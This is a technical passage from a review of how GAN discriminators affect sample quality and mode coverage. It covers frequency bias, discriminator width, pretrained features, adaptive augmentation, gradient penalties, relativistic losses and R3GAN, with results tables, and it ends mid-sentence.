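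When the real images had equally strong low and high frequencies, the discriminator corrected both at about the same pace. It had trouble with any frequency with low power. In photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, so fine detail is faint and therefore hard to learn.

The discriminator's architecture also damaged the gradient. Convolutional discriminators shrink the image in steps, and all three common ways of doing this left artefacts in the pixels. On small celebrity portraits, reconstructions using these three methods had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, of 24.2 to 25.5 decibels. A fully connected discriminator that never shrank the image reached 28.1 decibels, with about 45% less squared error than the best of the three.

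*Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reached a different conclusion after swapping the low and high frequencies in two photo datasets. GANs did considerably worse on the swapped images, although power was distributed just as unevenly across frequencies, so the paper concludes that GANs are biased against high frequencies regardless of how abundant they are. But the generator could account for the difference, because the paper tested complete GANs, and Schwarz and colleagues found that common ways of enlarging images inside the generator make high frequencies harder to produce.

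*Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) found that some discriminators gave the same predictions for an image's high frequencies alone as for the whole image. It describes high-frequency information as a shortcut that the discriminator relies on. Samples can still have poor fine detail, because a discriminator can use a difference to reject images without giving the generator a gradient that removes that difference.

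Schwarz and colleagues also fine-tuned StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN, with a second discriminator that received only the average power at each frequency. They then tested whether a separate classifier could identify generated images from their high-frequency power. An accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier did no better than guessing.

| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
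| Cats | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| FFHQ portraits | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

The generator got better at matching the average power at each frequency, which the added discriminator measured, but FID got worse on all three datasets. Very different images can have the same average power at each frequency, so the added discriminator could not detect whether a correction had damaged the picture.

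### Larger discriminators

The best-known evidence that larger networks improve sample quality comes from BigGAN. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) made every layer of the generator and discriminator 50% wider, which raised the Inception score on ImageNet from 76.9 to 93.0 and lowered FID from 12.39 to 9.54. Because they widened both networks, the gain cannot be attributed to the discriminator alone.

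The paper reports tests that changed only the discriminator. Both a smaller discriminator and dropout made training worse, although the paper gives no figures for the smaller network. The final model had an Inception score of about 99. The score peaked at 70 with dropout in the discriminator's last layer, and at 55 with a strong penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real images. Dropout and the penalty both prevented the sudden collapse that otherwise ended training. The discriminator already used spectral normalisation, so these results show the effect of additional smoothing and are consistent with the earlier finding that some smoothing helps.

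The discriminator also had to keep learning. When Brock and colleagues froze it shortly before training would have collapsed, the generator collapsed immediately, whereas the discriminator remained stable when they froze the generator instead. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. Giving it extra updates at that stage either did nothing or delayed collapse but slowed the generator's progress. Over whole training runs, two discriminator updates per generator update worked best out of the one to six tested.

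The number of parameters is a poor predictor of these gains. BigGAN-deep has four times as many layers as BigGAN, arranged in narrower blocks. At a resolution of 128 × 128, its discriminator has 34.6 million parameters, compared with 88.0 million for BigGAN, and its generator has 50.4 million, compared with 70.4 million. BigGAN-deep still had a lower FID, at 5.7 compared with 8.7.

How much width helps also depends on the data. On ImageNet, widening the networks beyond those of the final BigGAN did not help. On a collection of 292 million photographs, Brock and colleagues widened both networks by a further third and reduced FID from 18.84 to 13.75. They computed this FID with a different classifier, so the values are not comparable with those for ImageNet.

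### Pretrained features

Features learned on another task can also strengthen a discriminator. Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021), in *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, passed real and generated images through a frozen image classifier and trained discriminators on its internal features. They warn that doing this naively lets the discriminator dominate, so the generator's gradients vanish.

Their results on photographs of churches illustrate the problem. The table gives each FID divided by the score for an ordinary discriminator that receives pixels, so values below 1 are improvements.

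| Layers of the classifier, each with its own discriminator | Features as they are | Features randomly mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest only | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Two shallowest | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| All four | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| Deepest only | 5.08 | – |

Deep features describe the content of an image but discard much of its appearance. Training with a discriminator that received only these features gave an FID five times as high as training with the ordinary one. Adding the deep layers to the shallow ones also made FID worse, until Sauer and colleagues mixed the features across channels and scales with fixed random weights. They suspect that without this mixing, discriminators focus on a few prominent features and ignore the rest.

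Among the classifiers tested, small ones from the EfficientNet family performed best, with FIDs as low as 1.65, while a vision transformer with 318 million parameters gave an FID of 12.38. FID did not correlate with the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet.

The final model, Projected GAN, uses the generator of FastGAN, a GAN designed to train quickly, so comparing the two shows what the new discriminators contributed.

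| Dataset | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple rendered objects) | 3.24 → 0.89 | 0.600 → 0.640 | 0.650 → 0.735 |
| FFHQ | 12.69 → 3.08 | 0.716 → 0.654 | 0.184 → 0.464 |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.78 → 3.41 | 0.557 → 0.619 | 0.227 → 0.361 |
| LSUN-Bedrooms | 8.24 → 1.52 | 0.602 → 0.614 | 0.189 → 0.346 |
| LSUN-Church | 8.43 → 1.59 | 0.645 → 0.612 | 0.207 → 0.438 |

Recall rose on all five datasets, while precision rose on three and fell on two. The richer discriminators thus mainly improved coverage, the opposite of what we would expect if strong discriminators mainly enforced quality. Among the smaller datasets, a set of 1,360 flower photographs was an exception, with recall falling from 0.100 to 0.058 as precision rose from 0.611 to 0.816.

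The remaining faults fit the idea that a discriminator corrects only what its input contains. Some generated animals were realistic heads floating on blurry backgrounds. Sauer and colleagues link this to the classifier, because such networks identify objects almost as accurately without the background.

### Can pretrained features flatter FID?

Projected GAN and FID both rely on classifiers trained on ImageNet. A generator could therefore learn to match the features that FID measures without producing images that look better to people.

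*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) shows that FID can improve substantially without a clear improvement in the images. The researchers took 250,000 portraits from one StyleGAN2 generator and gave each a sampling weight chosen to minimise FID. This lowered FID from 5.30 to 1.78 without changing the generator, yet the portraits with high weights did not look clearly better than those with low weights. When the researchers computed the same distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4%.

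They then compared Projected GAN with StyleGAN2 on portraits at similar FID and recall. Projected GAN's faces were more distorted, and its CLIP-based distance was significantly higher. In ratings that Sauer and colleagues collected from 28 people, StyleGAN2 with data augmentation also did better on FFHQ, receiving 32% of the wins for fidelity compared with 5% for Projected GAN. Real photographs received most of the rest. Across all ten datasets in the study, however, Projected GAN received 25% and StyleGAN2 15%.

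Pretrained features did improve the generator, but by less than FID suggests. When Sauer and colleagues gave the models the same training budget, Projected GAN also had a better CLIP-based distance on FFHQ than StyleGAN2 (7.55 compared with 10.3). *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* recommends checking such gains with features from a network not trained on ImageNet. Its warning also applies to precision and recall, which usually rely on ImageNet classifiers, so the gain in recall may be inflated too.

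### When the discriminator memorises its data

Sinn and Rawat showed that a finite sample lets a flexible discriminator separate real from generated images point by point. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) observed the consequences in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, where they trained StyleGAN2 on FFHQ subsets of different sizes. FID fell in the same way at first for all subsets, then began to rise, and it rose earlier with fewer images. At about the same point, the discriminator's scores for real and generated images stopped overlapping. The discriminator also scored real portraits held out from training increasingly like generated ones.

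The gradients also deteriorated. The discriminator came to rely on a few features, so the generator could produce images that made no sense in other respects.

Memorisation does not always do this much harm. In BigGAN, the discriminator classified more than 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of held-out ones, no better than guessing, while the generator produced the best ImageNet samples of its time. Brock and colleagues consider this acceptable because the discriminator is meant to provide a useful gradient, not to generalise. Adlam and colleagues also found that their original discriminators generalised poorly. Yet on CIFAR-10, the independent discriminators measured the generated images as almost equally far from the training and test images, so the generators had not overfitted.

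### Augmentation as a remedy

Karras and colleagues reduced overfitting without making the discriminator smaller. They randomly rotated, shifted, rescaled and recoloured every image, real or generated, before passing it to the discriminator. The generator can then learn to produce distorted images. If the augmentation turns every image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° with equal probability, the discriminator receives the same mix of orientations whichever way up the originals were, so training does not favour upright images and the generator's orientation is left to chance.

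Skipping the augmentation some of the time solves this. If each image has an 80% chance of a random turn, 40% of upright originals stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other three orientations. Only a generator that produces upright images can match those proportions. In practice, the generated images always had the correct orientation when the chance of a turn was below about 85%.

The right amount of augmentation depends on how much the discriminator overfits, so the researchers adjusted it during training. They measured overfitting by

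r = average of sign(s) over training images

where s is the discriminator's raw score. A value of 0 means that equal numbers of training images have positive and negative scores, and 1 means that all are positive. The method, called adaptive discriminator augmentation or ADA, increases the probability of each augmentation when r exceeds 0.6, the value at which 80% of training images score above zero, and lowers it when r is below 0.6.

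With 2,000 training portraits, strong augmentation worked best among the fixed settings. With 140,000 portraits, the full dataset plus mirror images, every kind of augmentation made FID worse. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were still few enough for ADA to help, and FID fell to 2.42 from a previous record of 5.59.

Later methods pursued the same aim in different ways. *Deceive D* (2021) introduced adaptive pseudo augmentation (APA), which presents some generated images to the discriminator as real to reduce its confidence. *Adversarial Semantic Augmentation for Training Generative Adversarial Networks under Limited Data* (2025) varies semantic features instead of pixels, partly because rotation and cropping can mislead the generator.

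### Changing the width during training

*Improving GANs with A Dynamic Discriminator* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compares discriminators of two widths, using the same generator and three amounts of data. Halving every layer's width removes about three quarters of the weights. The paper also tests DynamicD, which changes the width gradually during training. The table gives FID on FFHQ and includes the paper's figures for the two augmentation methods.

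| StyleGAN2 discriminator | 100 images | 2,000 images | 140,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full width | 179.21 | 78.82 | 3.75 |
| Half width | 137.31 | 63.36 | 4.73 |
| Growing from half to full | 181.03 | 63.16 | 3.53 |
| Shrinking from full to half | 50.37 | 23.47 | 3.74 |
| Full width with ADA | 82.17 | 15.62 | 3.88 |
| Full width with APA | 65.31 | 16.91 | 3.67 |

The two fixed widths give some of the clearest evidence of when a strong discriminator stops helping. The wider one was better with 140,000 images and worse with 2,000 or 100. *Generating unrepresented proportions of geological facies using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) found a similar advantage for a small discriminator in a GAN that generates maps of rock types. When the researchers requested proportions of rock absent from the training data, the GAN produced the fewest outliers with the smallest of three discriminators,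 which had 0.3 million parameters.

Reducing capacity improved sample quality much less than ADA did. With 2,000 portraits, halving the width lowered FID by about 15 points, while ADA at full width lowered it by 63.

Shrinking the discriminator during training worked much better than fixing it at half width, although both discriminators ended at the same size. This is probably because DynamicD keeps a different random set of filters at each step, so the generator in effect trains against many overlapping discriminators, none of which can memorise the images as easily. Yang and colleagues note this effect. The large gains at 100 and 2,000 images are therefore weak evidence that low capacity itself helps.

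With ample data, the best schedule was the reverse, growing the discriminator during training. Yang and colleagues reason that crude early samples are easy to reject and that realistic ones later require a larger network. Doan and colleagues inferred a similar curriculum from their weights, with weak discriminators early and strong ones late. Growing the discriminator also lowered FID on three large LSUN datasets, from 4.44 to 3.87 on churches, from 6.20 to 5.33 on bridges and from 5.65 to 4.01 on bedrooms. All these results are FIDs, so they do not show whether the small discriminator improved coverage or the large one improved quality.

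A discriminator's strength also matters relative to the generator's. Sparse GANs, in which most connections between units are missing, make it possible to vary the two separately. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in the 2023 paper *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs*, measure the balance at each step by

balance ratio = (D_new − D_old) / (D_real − D_old)

D_old and D_new are the average scores of generated samples before and after the generator's update, and D_real is the average score of real images, all from the same discriminator. A ratio near 0 means the generator barely reduces the gap between generated and real scores. A ratio near 1 means it closes the gap in a single step, a sign that the discriminator is too weak. The paper uses the ratio to control the balance between the generator and discriminator during training. The ratio does not measure coverage, since a generator that moved every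 sample towards one high-scoring image would also have a high ratio.

### The gap between modes

More data and a better discriminator cannot remove every unrealistic sample if the generator is continuous. Such a generator must produce samples between separate modes to cover them, as the 2018 work on disconnected manifolds pointed out. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues, 2020) formalized this observation by proving an upper limit on the precision of a continuous generator that learns separate pieces of data from a single connected noise distribution.

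The two-cluster example shows how such a limit arises. Count a sample as good if it lies within 1.5, or three standard deviations, of −3 or 3. This leaves a gap 3 units wide. Suppose the generator's noise is Gaussian with variance 1, and a change of 1 in the noise moves the output by at most L. Noise values that lead to different clusters must then be at least 3/L apart, and the noise between them leads to bad samples. If the clusters receive equal shares, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which gives the smallest possible probability of such a separating region, implies

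share of bad samples ≥ 2Φ(3/(2L)) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. The minimum is 12% for L = 10 and 4% for L = 30. A steeper generator crosses the gap faster, but no finite slope removes the bad samples entirely.

The generator can also reduce them by neglecting a cluster. With L = 10, the minimum falls as the right cluster's share falls:

| Share of samples in the right cluster | Minimum share of bad samples |
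|---|---|
| 44% | 12% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% |

A strict discriminator pushes the generator to drop a mode under some losses but not others. KL(q‖p), which heavily penalises unrealistic samples, is 0.69 when the generator drops one cluster. When it covers both equally, KL(q‖p) is about 0.88 with L = 10 and about 0.25 with L = 30, so dropping a cluster is better at L = 10 but worse at L = 30. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.22 when the generator drops a cluster and about 0.05 when it covers both with L = 10, so a perfect discriminator used with the original objective would still favour full coverage.

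The theorem limits what a generator can produce, whatever discriminator it trains against. The claim that strong discriminators cause real GANs to drop modes for this reason is still an inference. To test it, researchers would have to strengthen the discriminator while limiting the generator's slope, and check whether whole modes disappear along with the samples in the gaps between them.

BigGAN offers a little indirect evidence. Its generator receives a class label as well as noise, so it can switch between classes without crossing a gap, but it may still have to cross gaps within a class. Brock and colleagues also tried discrete noise, which would allow jumps within a class too. In a baseline model, noise values of 0 or 1 raised the Inception score by 8% over Gaussian noise, but values of −1 or 1, which are just as discrete, made almost no difference. Continuous noise with every negative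 value replaced by zero raised the score most, by 15–20%. The gains therefore did not come simply from making the noise discrete.

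## Can a model have both broad coverage and high quality?

R3GAN, a 2025 GAN with a single large discriminator, improved on StyleGAN2 in both FID and recall. On FFHQ portraits at 256 × 256 pixels, its FID was 2.75 compared with StyleGAN2's 3.78, and its recall was 0.49 compared with 0.43. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, by Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, describes the model. R3GAN's discriminator is about as large as StyleGAN2's, so the gain did not require a small discriminator or a mixture of sizes like acGAN's. The model combines a smoother discriminator with a different loss, and the two changes can be examined separately.

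### Smoothing a large discriminator

Spectral normalisation divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm:

Ŵ = W / ‖W‖

Each layer then has a norm of 1, so the product of the norms, which bounds the network's slope, is also 1. If three layers had norms of 5, 8 and 10, the bound would fall from 400 to 1. The number of parameters stays the same. With ReLU activations, the score can also take every shape it could before, because rescaling the weights and biases only divides the original function by 400. But the scores of two images 0.01 apart can now differ by at most 0.01, so the discriminator can no longer confidently accept one and reject the other. It can still separate distant modes.

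Gradient penalties instead add a term to the discriminator's loss. WGAN-GP, from Gulrajani and colleagues, uses a one-centred penalty, which pushes the slope towards 1:

λ · E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], where x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)G(z)

Here λ sets the strength, and ε is a random number between 0 and 1, so x̂ lies on the line between a real and a generated image. Zero-centred penalties push the slope towards 0 at the samples themselves:

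R1 = (γ/2) · E_{x∼p}[‖∇s(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) · E_{x∼q}[‖∇s(x)‖²]

R1 applies to real images and R2 to generated ones. As before, s is the raw score, and γ sets the strength.

The target slope matters at the end of training. Once the generator matches the data, the discriminator should be flat, or it will push the generator away again. Huang and colleagues give this as the reason that one-centred penalties fail to converge. Consider a single real point at 0, a generator that outputs a single point θ, and a critic f(x) = wx. The generator tries to raise wθ and the critic tries to lower it. Without a penalty, this is the game described earlier in which both players spiral away from the equilibrium. With R1, γ = 1 and steps of size η = 0.1, the critic's update becomes

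w_new = w − η(θ + w)

and after 100 steps the distance has shrunk to about 1% of its starting value. A one-centred penalty pulls the size of w towards 1 even when θ is already 0, so the critic moves the generator off the correct answer.

Where the penalties apply may matter more for a missing mode. In the two-cluster example, the optimal discriminator is steep only in the gap between the clusters. R1 and R2 barely penalise steepness there because the gap contains almost no samples, so the discriminator can stay almost flat at the covered cluster. WGAN-GP's penalty covers the gap because half of the lines it samples along run from one cluster to the other. Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere.

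Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020) directly compared smoothing and shrinking in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*. They trained a convolutional GAN on CIFAR-10, and smoothing with spectral normalisation improved its FID from 49.1 to 28.1 without changing the size of either network. Halving the number of channels in both networks, with the normalisation still in place, worsened FID to 33.9. However, this shrank the generator as well as the discriminator, and FID doesn't separate coverage from quality. The BigGAN experiments with a strong gradient penalty also showed that more smoothing is not always better.

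### Coarse feedback first, fine feedback later

Gradient penalties are closely related to input noise. For the original GAN loss, R1 approximates adding Gaussian noise of variance γ to the real data, and R2 does the same for generated data. The approximation holds only for small amounts of noise, so it does not cover the earlier calculation, where noise wide enough to bridge the gap between the two clusters gave the generator a useful slope.

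Huang and colleagues use this connection to move from coarse to fine feedback during training. On FFHQ at 256 × 256, they lower γ from 150 to 15 over the first 20 million of 200 million training images. They reason that the real and generated distributions are far apart at first, so heavier smoothing makes learning easier. DynamicD changed the discriminator's width for a similar purpose, but Huang and colleagues keep all 23 million of the discriminator's parameters throughout training.

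Diffusion-GAN (2022) adds noise of randomly chosen strength to real and generated images and gives the discriminator that strength as an extra input. The method widens the range of strengths when the discriminator becomes overconfident, so the noise follows the state of training rather than simply fading. Huang and colleagues list an FID of 3.19 on CIFAR-10 for StyleGAN2 trained this way, compared with 2.42 for StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation, though the two setups may differ in other ways.

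A generator can also receive coarse and fine feedback at the same time from one discriminator. Hyun and colleagues do this in GAT, a GAN in which both networks are transformers. They found that the early layers of a transformer generator contributed little to the image. They therefore divided the generator into stages, each of which outputs an image x_k, and blurred these images with noise before passing them to the discriminator:

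α_k · x_k + √(1 − α_k²) · ε

The weight α_k increases with each stage and reaches 1 at the last, so the final image has no noise. An early stage only has to match the broad structure that remains visible under heavy noise, while the last stage also has to match the detail. Doan and colleagues wanted discriminators of different sizes to divide the task in the same way.

GAT also uses a cheaper version of the zero-centred penalties:

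(1/σ²) · |s(x) − s(x + ε)|²

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the change in score is approximately the slope times the noise, so the average of this expression is close to ‖∇s(x)‖². It requires only a second evaluation of the discriminator, whereas the exact penalty requires the gradient of a gradient.

### The direction of the divergence

The loss can favour quality or coverage even when the discriminator stays the same. The clearest examples are the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution p and the model distribution q. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), mainly penalises missing modes, while reverse KL, KL(q‖p), mainly penalises unrealistic samples.

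Poole, Alemi and colleagues (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, use the discriminator to estimate either. The raw score of an optimal discriminator is log(p/q), and any divergence of the form E_q[f(p/q)] can be estimated from that score on generated samples alone. The generator's objective is then one of the following:

- Non-saturating: average of log(1 + exp(−s))
- Reverse KL: average of −s
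- Forward KL: average of s·exp(s)

The table gives the value of each in the two-cluster example, assuming an optimal discriminator.

| Generator | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Non-saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Left cluster only | 35.3 | 0.69 | 1.10 |
| One broad Gaussian, N(0, 9.25) | 1.1 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Forward KL strongly favours the broad Gaussian, which covers both clusters but also puts probability in the gap between them. Reverse KL and the non-saturating objective favour the generator that omits a cluster. When Poole and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to two unequal modes, the non-saturating objective had an even stronger tendency than reverse KL to concentrate on the larger mode.

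These values describe what the discriminator can measure, but they do not determine which way the samples move, because the discriminator stays fixed during the generator's update. By the chain rule, the forward KL objective multiplies the slope of the score s by (1 + s)·exp(s). When s is above −1, this factor is positive, so minimising the objective lowers the score. The score at the covered cluster is log ½, or −0.69, so the update would push samples away from the missing cluster, even though the objective favours coverage in theory. The push would be negligible, because the slope at the covered cluster is practically zero.

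Poole and colleagues found that generator objectives favouring coverage gave more varied images with no visible loss of quality. They trained identical networks on CIFAR-10 with several generator objectives, always using the standard discriminator loss. Objectives that strongly favoured realism produced too many green and brown images, while squared Hellinger distance and forward KL produced more varied colours and classes. One possible reason is that forward KL pushes samples away from the highest-scoring points, which spreads them out. They judged the images by eye and did not measure coverage. They also noted that the objectives that most favoured realism did not produce especially good images, so giving up coverage did not reliably improve quality.

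### Two discriminators with opposite objectives

The scores of D2GAN's two discriminators can be any positive number. The discriminators maximise, and the generator minimises,

c₁·E_p[log D₁] − E_q[D₁] − E_p[D₂] + c₂·E_q[log D₂]

The score D₁ is high on real data and D₂ is high on generated data. Their optimal values are c₁p/q and c₂q/p. Substituting these leaves the generator to minimise, apart from a constant,

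c₁·KL(p‖q) + c₂·KL(q‖p)

With c₁ = c₂ = 1, this sum is about 36 when the generator produces only the left cluster, so the discriminators clearly detect the missing mode. But the gradient at the covered centre is only about 2 × 10⁻³⁰, because both optimal scores are flat there.

The loss helps more once a few samples have reached a neglected mode. Its gradient multiplies the slope of log(p/q) by c₁p/q + c₂. Where real data are ten times as dense as generated samples (p/q = 10), this multiplier is 11, compared with 0.09 under the non-saturating loss, so a few samples there can have a much larger effect on the generator's update.

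Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs*, replace the logarithmic and linear terms with other functions. One version uses the family

ℓ_α(t) = α/(α − 1) · (1 − t^((α−1)/α))

with a parameter α₁ in place of the logarithm and α₂ in place of the linear term. If α₂ is greater than α₁, the first discriminator's optimal score becomes

D₁ = (c₁p/q)^(α₁α₂/(α₂ − α₁))

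D2GAN is the limiting case in which the exponent is 1. The chosen values, α₁ = 0.6 and α₂ = 0.9, give an exponent of 1.8, so the score responds more sharply to an imbalance between real and generated data. For any choice of functions, the generator minimises a weighted sum of two divergences, one from p to q and one from q to p.

On a ring of eight clusters, an ordinary GAN collapsed onto different modes as training went on, while D2GAN and the new version both covered the whole ring. Each discriminator had only one hidden layer, so two simple discriminators can be enough for such data when their objectives complement each other. The new version converged faster than D2GAN, but its learning rate was also five times as high, and Chandana and colleagues tuned its settings. They did not test the models on images.

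### Scoring real and generated samples in pairs

A relativistic loss does not score real and generated samples separately. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, defines a discriminator as relativistic if its output depends on the difference between the score of a real sample and that of a generated one. In the version used by R3GAN, each network minimises the average of its own expression over pairs of real and generated samples:

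- Discriminator: log(1 + exp(s(G(z)) − s(x)))
- Generator: log(1 + exp(s(x) − s(G(z))))

Sun and colleagues explain why this might prevent mode collapse. Suppose the data are two points, x₁ and x₂, and the generator also outputs two points. The discriminator can be any continuous function and always reaches its optimum. The table gives the value that the generator minimises, scaled so that the best possible value is the same for both losses.

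| Generated points | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| One on x₁, one on x₂ | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Both on x₁ | −0.48 | −0.35 |
| One on x₁, one elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |

When both generated points are on x₁, the optimal discriminator outputs 1/3 at x₁ and 1 at x₂, as in the two-cluster example. To reach x₂, one generated point must first leave x₁, which raises the ordinary loss from −0.48 to −0.35. Collapse is therefore a bad basin, meaning that every small move away from it raises the loss. Under the paired loss, the value stays at −0.35 while the point moves and falls to −0.69 when it reaches x₂.

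Sun and colleagues extend this to n distinct data points. The ordinary loss has n^n − n! bad basins, or about 10 billion for ten data points. There is one for each way of placing all the generated points on real points so that at least two land on the same one. The paired loss has none, because from any arrangement there is a path to the best one along which the loss never rises.

But a path along which the loss never rises can still be flat. In the two-point example, the generated point receives no gradient between x₁ and x₂, so the generator has no direction to follow even though the theorem rules out a barrier. Sun and colleagues say that an algorithm may not follow the path. Their proof also assigns each generated point a fixed real partner, while training typically draws pairs at random. The proof extends to neural networks only if the generator and discriminator are both large enough,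 so it supports changing the loss for a strong discriminator and gives no reason to use a weak one.

Their experiments suggest that the basins affect real training. With clusters at 0 and 4 and four-layer networks, the ordinary GAN's discriminator came close to one third at 0 and 1 at 4, the values predicted for collapse. The generator eventually escaped, taking about 800 iterations with the paired loss, roughly a third as long as with the ordinary loss. Widening the networks sped up escape under both losses, which is hard to reconcile with the view that lower capacity helps a generator recover missing modes. However, the researchers widened both the generator and the discriminator.

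On CIFAR-10, they compared the losses in convolutional networks of several widths. The table gives FID.

| Networks | Ordinary loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full width, no spectral normalisation | 49.1 | 33.8 |
| Full width, spectral normalisation | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| Half width, spectral normalisation | 33.9 | 32.7 |
| Quarter width, spectral normalisation | 52.6 | 45.4 |

Pairing made a large difference without spectral normalisation but very little with it, except in the narrowest networks. Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation already smooths the loss landscape. The benefit also depended on the data. On STL-10, another dataset of small photographs, the paired loss without normalisation did slightly worse than the ordinary one (FID 52.5 versus 50.4).

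### R3GAN

Huang and colleagues combined the paired loss with both zero-centred penalties, R1 and R2. They prove that gradient descent on the paired loss does not always converge without a penalty, but that it does converge with either one if training starts close enough to the solution.

Early in training, the generator is far from that solution, which may be why full coverage of Stacked-MNIST required both penalties and the paired loss. With R1 alone, training still diverged when γ was changed from 0.1 to 100. Huang and colleagues explain that a powerful discriminator can satisfy R1 by being flat at the real images while staying steep at generated ones. With both penalties, switching from the ordinary loss to the paired one also reduced the divergence from the correct proportions from 0.927 to 0.078.

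All of these runs used the same discriminator architecture, so capacity cannot explain the differences. Frequent regularisation also mattered. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalties only once every eight batches, training failed completely on Stacked-MNIST and on several toy datasets, including a grid of 25 clusters.

One experiment on portraits removed StyleGAN2's special features and then rebuilt the model step by step, while the discriminator's size barely changed. Each version trained until its discriminator had processed 5 million real images.

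| Version | FID | Discriminator parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 | 24.0 |
| Special features removed | 12.46 | 24.0 |
| Paired loss with R1 and R2 | 11.65 | 24.0 |
| Modern residual blocks | 9.95 | 23.3 |
| Wider blocks with grouped convolutions | 7.05 | 23.0 |

After the features were removed, the new loss improved FID by only 0.8 points, and the new architecture improved it by 4.6. Better regularisation therefore did little for FID here on its own, though Huang and colleagues credit it with making the other changes possible. The discriminators had similar numbers of parameters but may not have been able to represent the same functions, because grouped convolutions allowed much wider layers within the same budget. The redesign also changed the generator, so the experiment does not isolate the better discriminator's contribution. The paper gives no error bars for these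 runs.

The table gives results for the fully trained models.

| Dataset | FID | Recall | Discriminator parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 0.57 | 21.3 |
| FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 0.53 | 22.4 |
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 0.49 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 1.27 | 0.63 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | 0.59 | 107.2 |

On CIFAR-10, StyleGAN-XL's FID of 1.85 was slightly better than R3GAN's, but its recall was only 0.47, and its discriminator had 125 million parameters. R3GAN had better coverage with a smaller discriminator, but StyleGAN-XL also relies on a pretrained ImageNet classifier, which can improve FID more than it improves the images. On ImageNet at 64 × 64, R3GAN's recall was well above BigGAN-deep's 0.48 and slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. The paper does not report precision, so its only evidence for sample quality is FID and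 example images.

Huang and colleagues also tried larger models. Adding capacity to the layers that process images at low resolution generally did not improve FID and led to faster overfitting, while adding it to the high-resolution layers always improved FID. These tests enlarged the whole model, so they do not isolate the discriminator's effect, but they suggest that where capacity is added matters as well as how much.

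### Variety within a mode

A generator can reach every mode and still produce too little variety within each one. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, study cases in which many different noise vectors lead to nearly the same output. Their remedy adds a third network, which receives a generated sample and has to identify the noise vector that produced it from all those in the batch. If the network assigns a similarity score ℓ_ij to sample i and noise vector j, the extra loss is the average of

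−log[exp(ℓ_ii) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_ij)]

The generator can lower this loss by making its outputs easier to tell apart. This method leaves the discriminator unchanged. It pairs noise with samples, whereas the relativistic loss pairs real samples with generated ones.

The clearest test used data spread evenly around a ring, with no separate modes to miss. "Coverage" here means the stricter metric from Naeem and colleagues.

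| Training | Precision | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 0.981 | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| With R1 | 0.907 | 0.948 | 0.372 |
| With noise pairing | 0.970 | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| With both | 0.975 | 0.944 | 0.841 |

R1 raised recall to 0.948, but most samples were still concentrated on short stretches of the ring. Replacing the ordinary loss with R3GAN's did not fix this in the plotted examples either. On a mixture of separate Gaussian clusters, R1 and noise pairing worked best together, with a recall of 0.957, compared with 0.267 for R1 alone and 0.494 for noise pairing alone. R1's recall of 0.267 suggests that it left much of the data uncovered, although Lin, Huang and Liu describe it as avoiding mode dropping in this test.

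A generator with a many-to-one mapping can still match the data exactly. It could ignore half of its noise inputs, for example, if the other half provided enough variation. The failure on the ring is that the samples are uneven, which an ideal discriminator would detect as differences in density.

On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, noise pairing raised StyleGAN2's coverage from 0.637 to 0.731, while precision and recall hardly changed. With adaptive augmentation, coverage was 0.780 without noise pairing and 0.784 with it, because augmentation had already provided most of the coverage gain. Augmentation also raised recall from 0.425 to 0.575, though the augmented runs were longer and used a weaker R1 penalty.

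### Transformer GANs in 2025 and 2026

GANs are again among the best one-step image generators by FID. On ImageNet at 256 × 256, GAT reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 epochs, while MeanFlow, a one-step model related to diffusion, reached 3.43 after 240. GAT uses the paired loss and approximate versions of both R3GAN penalties. Its discriminator also learns to match features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, so its results do not come from smoothing and the loss alone.

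CAT, the successor model that Hyun and colleagues published in 2026, has the generator output images at several resolutions and a discriminator that judges each one separately. They found that this can give conflicting feedback. A low-resolution image may move towards one realistic picture while the final image moves towards another. To measure the disagreement, they enlarged each intermediate image x_k to the size of the final image x_K and calculated

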